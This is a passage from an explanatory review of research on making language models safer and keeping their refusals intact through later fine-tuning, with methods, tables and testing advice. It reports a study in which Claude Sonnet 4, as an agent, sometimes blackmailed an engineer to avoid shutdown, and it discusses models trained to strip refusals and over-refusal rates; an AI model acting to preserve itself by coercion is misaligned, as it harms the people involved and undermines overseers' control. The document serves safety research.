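Safety was one aim among many in Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, whereas Yuan and colleagues tested a reward designed specifically for it. They trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One learned either to comply or to refuse, and the other learned to give as much help as the policy allowed, using the reward $h\cdot s$. The two versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data.

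The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, so it was closer to ordinary use than most benchmarks. A model judge graded four replies to each prompt. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the others. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale.

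People who compared replies without seeing OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the new version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The share of clearly unsafe replies fell by a third.

OpenAI's released models showed larger differences. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. When it gave an unsafe reply about dangerous biology, graders rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. But GPT-5 was also more capable and had different training data, so the controlled experiment is better evidence for the method.

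Even that experiment does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had also changed the demonstrations used before it. Those demonstrations taught the model to choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. The result supports the whole approach but does not show how much each stage contributed.

### How well the training carries over

A model can earn a high reward in training without becoming safer under other conditions. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with safety instructions in the prompt and then tested it without them. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, achieved the highest average training reward but did not make the model's replies to new prompts any safer without the instructions. Another method, which tries small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score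 well, cut the share of unsafe replies from 15.4% to 9.9%. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because the methods used different training prompts and the same judge model scored replies in both training and testing.

Kutasov and colleagues studied which training data carry over to new situations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent in fictional scenarios where it could do something unethical to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It acted unethically 22% of the time on average.

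Training the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the AI behaved well, cut its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

A dataset about a twenty-eighth the size of the set of test-like scenarios produced the same improvement on the test, and the model trained on it did better in a separate audit. In the smaller dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and the AI gave thoughtful advice, but the AI itself was never tempted to do anything wrong. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude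 should behave and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They also found that the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary harmful chats in reinforcement learning made the model improve faster on the agent scenarios, even though it never needed the tools. The experiments measured an agent's misconduct, so they provide only indirect evidence about toxic replies in a chat. But they suggest that safety training based only on chat logs can leave gaps when the model is used for other kinds of tasks.

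Other Anthropic research is mixed on how well alignment training generalizes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success with ten specific problems, including deception and compliance with prompts designed to get past refusals. AI agents searched for training methods that reduced each problem, and the best methods also worked on a new benchmark, in audits with long conversations and on larger models. These problems already had good public tests, which may make them easier to fix than a model's character in general.

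Evidence from a model's internal activity suggests that post-training suppresses bad traits without erasing them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied four traits in Olmo 3 7B (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor). For each trait, the researchers took the model's average internal activity when it wrote text with the trait and subtracted the average when it wrote text without it. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activity while it answers a neutral question strengthens the trait.

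Researchers could extract directions for steering the model towards evil, sycophancy or impoliteness after only 0.22% of pretraining. SFT made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, probably because the demonstrations were polite. It was mainly DPO that made the model harder to steer towards evil or sycophancy, and reinforcement learning added little resistance. But directions from early pretraining still worked on the finished model, so the capacity for these traits had survived every stage.

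DPO made Olmo 3 7B harder to steer towards evil, but Latif and colleagues found that the same stage made it more likely to answer harmful requests. These results are compatible because a model can help with a harmful request simply by being obliging. Making a chatbot's character less hostile may therefore do little to stop it from writing threats for a user.

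## Keeping a model safe when it is trained on new user data

Continuing to train a chatbot on new conversations can bring back harmful behaviour that safety training had suppressed. Each round of training changes the weights that produce refusals, and the loss on ordinary chats does not penalize the model for refusing less often. Developers can protect refusals by adding safety examples to the new data, correcting suspicious replies, changing the training loss or repairing the weights afterwards.

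### How a short training run can undo a developer's work

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell tested small open models from Google, Meta and Microsoft in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024). They gave each model 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 chosen because they were severely toxic. They counted a response as toxic only if a classifier detected abuse aimed at a group, such as an ethnic or religious one.

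The researchers trained each developer's finished model for one pass on Dolly's 15,000 examples and tested it again. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The table gives the share of toxic outputs:

| Model | Base model | After the developer's tuning | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
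| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| **Gemma 2B** | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| **Phi-3 mini** | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| **Phi-3.5 mini** | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' tuning reduced toxicity in all four models that have a public base version. Training on Dolly then made five of the six models more toxic, although the dataset's makers did not intend it to contain toxic text. The change in Llama 2 was too small to distinguish from chance.

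Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training. If so, their toxicity rates should return towards those of the base models, as happened with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. But Gemma 2B became more toxic than its base model. The models may instead have picked up patterns from Dolly, which would give them all similar rates. The rates did move closer together, from a range of 0.6–6.3% to one of 5.8–8.8%, but six models are too few to show which explanation is right.

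The researchers also tested 12 versions of these models that other people had trained and published. A version of Llama 2 trained to remove its refusals produced toxic text 10.0% of the time, while a Gemma 2 version made for the same purpose stayed at 0.8%. A customer-support version of Gemma 2B produced toxic text 2.4% of the time, up from 1.1%. None of the 12 came with published safety results, so people who downloaded them could not find out about such changes without running their own tests.

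### Replaying old safety examples

The simplest protection is to mix safety examples into each new batch. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared this with methods from continual learning, a field that studies how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. The most reliable method in their tests was Dark Experience Replay (DER), which works as follows:

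1. After safety training, save a set of harmful requests and refusals, along with the raw scores (logits) that the model gives to each possible next token.
2. While training on new data, keep running the model on the saved examples.
3. Penalize the model when its scores differ from the saved ones.

The loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f(x)-z\rVert^2\right]
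$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new data, $f(x)$ is the model's current scores for a saved example, $z$ is the saved scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the safe model gave "Sorry" a score of 4 and "Sure" a score of 1 as the first word of its response. If these were the only options, it would start with "Sorry" 95% of the time. If new training changed the scores to 2.5 and 3, that share would fall to 38%, and the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ would be $1.5^2+2^2=6.25$.

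Alssum and colleagues first gave Llama 2 7B's base model 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They then trained it on maths problems, film reviews or code, with a set of safety examples equal to 5% of the new data. In some runs, a tenth of the new data was harmful. The table gives the harmful rates:

| New data | No protection | Safety examples mixed in | DER |
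|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths, clean** | 66.0% | not reported | 0.5% |
| **Reviews, clean** | 6.2% | not reported | 0.7% |
| **Code, clean** | 46.4% | not reported | 0.5% |
| **Maths, 10% harmful** | 76.7% | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| **Reviews, 10% harmful** | 78.3% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| **Code, 10% harmful** | 86.9% | 7.2% | 1.7% |

Mixing in safety examples provided most of the benefit, and saving the old scores added a little more. DER needed few examples. Cutting the number from 250 to 50 raised the harmful rate on the maths data with harmful examples only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

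The main drawback of DER was over-refusal. After training on the data with harmful examples, models protected by DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with about 1% for unprotected models. DER also lowered accuracy on maths problems from 24.8% to 22.0% when models were trained on clean data.

Learning without Forgetting needs no saved safety examples. It keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to that of the original model. This held the harmful rate to 2.7% when a tenth of the maths data was harmful, but the rate rose to 55.6% when a fifth was. DER's rate was 3.5% in the same test. A developer who does not know how much of a batch is harmful is therefore safer using saved safety examples.

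The starting model had only this short safety training, which new data may undo more easily than the safety training of a commercial chatbot. So the results are better evidence about which methods work than about how much safety a large chatbot would lose.

### Replacing suspicious replies

Developers can also turn a suspicious example into a lesson in how to reply. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025), in *TuneShield*, report the same filtering results as *Optimus*, described earlier, and add two further stages. Their full method has four steps:

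1. A safety-trained model reads each exchange and judges whether it would be safe to continue. If it gives "no" a probability above 0.5, the exchange counts as toxic.
2. The same kind of model writes a kind, harmless reply to replace the toxic one.
3. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the corrected dataset.
4. Preference training (DPO) then teaches the chatbot to prefer each new reply to the toxic reply it replaced.

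The table shows how often Llama 2 7B's chat version gave toxic replies to toxic messages after training on the two datasets from *Optimus*:

| Treatment of flagged exchanges | Offensive replies | Subtler problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept unchanged** | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| **Deleted** | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| **Reply replaced** | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| **Reply replaced, then DPO** | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Replacing the replies worked much better than deleting the exchanges, even though the same classifier picked the exchanges in both cases. Both methods left in the toxic exchanges that the classifier missed, but the new replies showed the model how to respond to similar messages. Replacement even led to fewer toxic replies than training only on clean conversations.

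DPO did not make up for skipping the replacement step. When Cheruvu and colleagues used DPO without first training the model on the corrected replies, the rate of subtler problems was still 30.9%.

A weak classifier also limited the benefit. When OpenAI's moderation tool chose the exchanges, replacement lowered the rate of offensive replies only to 27.5%, and DPO lowered it to 15.4%. The full method roughly doubled the training time and made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary replies. Cheruvu and colleagues designed it only to stop a chatbot from learning toxic language from new data, not to preserve its refusals of dangerous requests, so a developer would need to combine it with another protection.

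### Keeping refusals in the training loss

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may receive a dataset made up entirely of harmful examples. A filter that worked perfectly would leave nothing to train on, and one that missed a few hundred examples could leave enough to undo the model's safety training. In November 2026, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, presented SAFEHOLD, a method that does not try to identify the harmful examples. Instead, it adds refusals to the loss at every training step:

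1. Before training, the company chooses eight harmful requests and writes one refusal for all of them. It records how likely the original model is to start its reply to each request with each possible token.
2. At each step, the company calculates the ordinary loss on the customer's example.
3. It adds a penalty if the model's probabilities for the first token have moved away from the recorded ones.
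4. It adds the ordinary training loss for the complete refusal, so that the model also learns to finish it.
5. It updates the weights once, using the sum of all three.

In symbols,

$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}}+0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{start}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}},\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{start}}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{v}p_i(v)\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}
$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the current probability that the reply to request $i$ starts with token $v$, and $q_i(v)$ is the original probability.

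The complete refusal matters because a model can start to refuse and then help anyway. After Tian and colleagues trained a Qwen coding model on harmful examples, it was at least 90% likely to begin with a refusal for 32 test requests, but it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

The main experiment trained five models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 harmful examples and tested them with harmful coding requests. A judge scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack:

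| Training | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| **None (original models)** | 52.0% |
| **Harmful data, no protection** | 95.1% |
| **With the first-token penalty only** | 71.9% |
| **With the refusal loss only** | 43.3% |
| **With both (SAFEHOLD)** | 23.1% |

SAFEHOLD made the models safer than the originals, but the originals were not very safe in this test. A success rate of 23.1% is still high, and the main experiment does not show how the method would affect a mostly harmless batch of chats.

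The unprotected models helped with nearly all the harmful requests, yet they refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 4.3% for the original models and 2.7% with SAFEHOLD. This needs an explanation, because training a model to comply would normally make it refuse less. SAFEHOLD was also sensitive to its settings. For one model, the average attack success rate was 34.8% with the normal weight on the refusal loss, 69.7% with half that weight, and 59.2% with twice that weight. Developers should therefore test the settings on their own model before relying on them.

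### Repairing the weights afterwards

If a model has already lost some of its safety training, the developer can put some of its old weights back. Yang and colleagues, whose experiment with leftover harmful examples appeared earlier, developed a method for choosing which ones:

1. Run 256 harmful prompts through the original model and the fine-tuned one, and average each model's internal activity at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
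2. Calculate how changing each weight in the fine-tuned model would bring its average closer to the original.
3. Find the weights for which moving back towards the original value would help. Of these, restore the 0.2% with the largest expected effect.
4. Repeat for up to 20 rounds, and stop if performance on the new task falls by more than 5%.

Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and lowered another from 0.30 to 0.26. If lowering either weight would bring the averages closer, the method can restore the first to 0.50. It leaves the second at 0.26, because restoring it to 0.30 would raise it.

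If task performance falls too far in the first five rounds, the method starts again, this time undoing after each round the fifth of the restorations that seem to have hurt the new task most. Only nine of the 125 fine-tuned models in the study needed this.

Across all 125 models, the average harmful rate fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task performance fell by 2.93%. The method also worked on models trained on only 100 harmful examples, reducing their average harmful rate from 41.8% to 0.92%. Yang and colleagues found that further training on refusals was less effective at restoring safety.

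The repair only works for developers who have a safe original model with the same structure. In several cases, the repaired Gemma and Mistral models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals. In the repaired Gemma 2B, the internal activity for harmless prompts had become more like that for harmful ones. This could also make the model refuse more harmless prompts, so developers should test for this after a repair.

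### Why safety training should not only come last

Another option is to train on the new conversations first and repeat the safety training afterwards. Zhao, Deng and colleagues tested this with LLaMA 7B in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023). They trained a safe version of the model on a mixture of useful tasks and biased or toxic text, then on safe examples. They measured forgetting by how much the wording shared between the model's replies and the training replies decreased.

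The model forgot the unsafe examples faster than the useful ones, but it forgot some of both. Bias and toxicity scores run from about 0 (safe) towards 1, and the task score measures how well the model answered questions about a text:

| Training | Bias | Task score | Toxicity | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed data** | 0.57 | 82.4 | 0.45 | 76.6 |
| **Mixed data, then safety training** | 0.01 | 75.7 | 0.05 | 68.1 |
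| **Mixed data after ForgetFilter** | 0.08 | 83.1 | 0.11 | 77.8 |

Safety training at the end removed nearly all the measured bias and toxicity, but lowered the task scores by 7 to 9 points. The safe examples also had to address the same kind of harm as the unsafe ones. Otherwise, the model did not forget the unsafe examples faster than the useful ones.

The forgetting was also temporary. Zhao and colleagues alternated between safety training and training on the mixed data, which contained the same biased examples each time. The bias returned as soon as the model was trained on those examples again, and it grew stronger over repeated rounds. A company that leaves the same harmful chats in its dataset and relies on a final round of safety training could bring the problem back with every update.

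The team's ForgetFilter method finds unsafe examples by training a temporary copy of the model on all the data, then on safe examples, and checking which examples the copy forgets most. It removes those, and the developer trains the original model on the rest. The method was less accurate when a quarter of the data was unsafe than when half or three-quarters was, so it may work less well on chat logs, where harmful replies are rarer.

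Mixing in safe examples reduced the bias score only from 0.57 to 0.41 and the toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.43 in this study, whereas Alssum and colleagues found that a small number of safety examples prevented most harmful answers. A likely reason is that half of Zhao and colleagues' mixed data was unsafe by default, compared with a tenth in the other study. The types of harm also differed. A few examples seem to preserve refusals more easily than unbiased or polite language, but no experiment has compared them directly.

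### Testing the model before and after

Developers need to give the old and new models the same requests, because a 4% rate of harmful responses on one test set is hard to compare with a 3% rate on another. The test should include harmful requests, harmless ones that sound harmful, and ordinary tasks. If it included only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything could appear to be an improvement.

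Using the same requests also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose $b$ of $n$ requests get a safe answer before training and a harmful one afterwards, while $c$ change in the opposite direction. The change in the harmful rate and its approximate 95% margin of error are

$$
\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}
$$

If a model answers the same 700 requests before and after training, and 14 answers become harmful while four become safe, the harmful rate has risen by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.6. If the rate rose from 2.9% to 4.3% on two different sets of 700 requests, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 3.4, so the developer could not tell whether the model had become less safe.

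Average scores can hide changes in how a model responds to one kind of request. Hawkins and colleagues found no clear overall difference between Llama 3.1 and versions that other people had trained for German or Chinese. On the severely toxic prompts, however, the German version produced toxic text less often than the original (5.7% compared with 7.2%), and the Chinese version produced it more often (10.2%).

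Testing each request once is not enough either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a model that refused a request once and made racist remarks another time, so a single test could have passed or failed it. If a model answers a request harmfully 20% of the time, one attempt has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and five attempts have a 33% chance.

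Testers should also let the model finish its answer. Hawkins and colleagues stopped each output after 50 tokens. That is often long enough to find an insult, but stopping there could miss harmful instructions that follow an apology.

The training run adds more uncertainty. Developers can measure this by repeating the training with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. If five runs gave harmful rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 8%, the average would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 7%. Asking one of these models thousands more questions would measure that model's rate precisely, but not how much the runs differ. Developers should still test the exact copy that users will get, since it could be the one with the 8% rate.

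### One new batch from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to train its chatbot on 50,000 new conversations, 500 of which contain a harmful reply. The numbers are invented, and the studies above did not test all these steps together, but their results suggest the following order:

1. Test the current model and save its answers. Without this baseline, the company could mistake an old problem for a new one.
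2. Run a guard model over whole conversations. If it catches 80% of the harmful replies, it will find 400 and miss 100. Delete most of the flagged conversations and write better replies for the rest. This step catches harm that a guard model can recognize.
3. Score the remaining examples by their likely effect on refusals, for instance with a gradient-based filter, and remove the worst. This catches harmless-looking examples that weaken safety.
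4. Add about 2,500 safety examples, including some from earlier rounds and plenty of harmless requests that sound harmful. The refusals counteract the 100 missed replies and the forgetting that clean chats can cause. The harmless requests limit over-refusal.
5. Train at least three copies with different seeds. A large difference between them shows that the result depends partly on chance.
6. Repeat the original tests on every copy. Harmful requests reveal lost refusals, abusive messages reveal toxic language the model has picked up, and ordinary tasks reveal lost skills. If preference training follows, test again afterwards, because it made Tulu 3 less safe.
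7. If the harmful rate has risen, read the new failures. When most concern one subject, such as stalking, search the batch for missed examples, remove them and retrain. When refusals have weakened across many subjects, try restoring some of the original weights. Then repeat all the tests, since the repair can affect task performance and over-refusal.
8. Keep a record of the removed conversations and check future batches for copies, so that the next update does not teach the model the same behaviour again.
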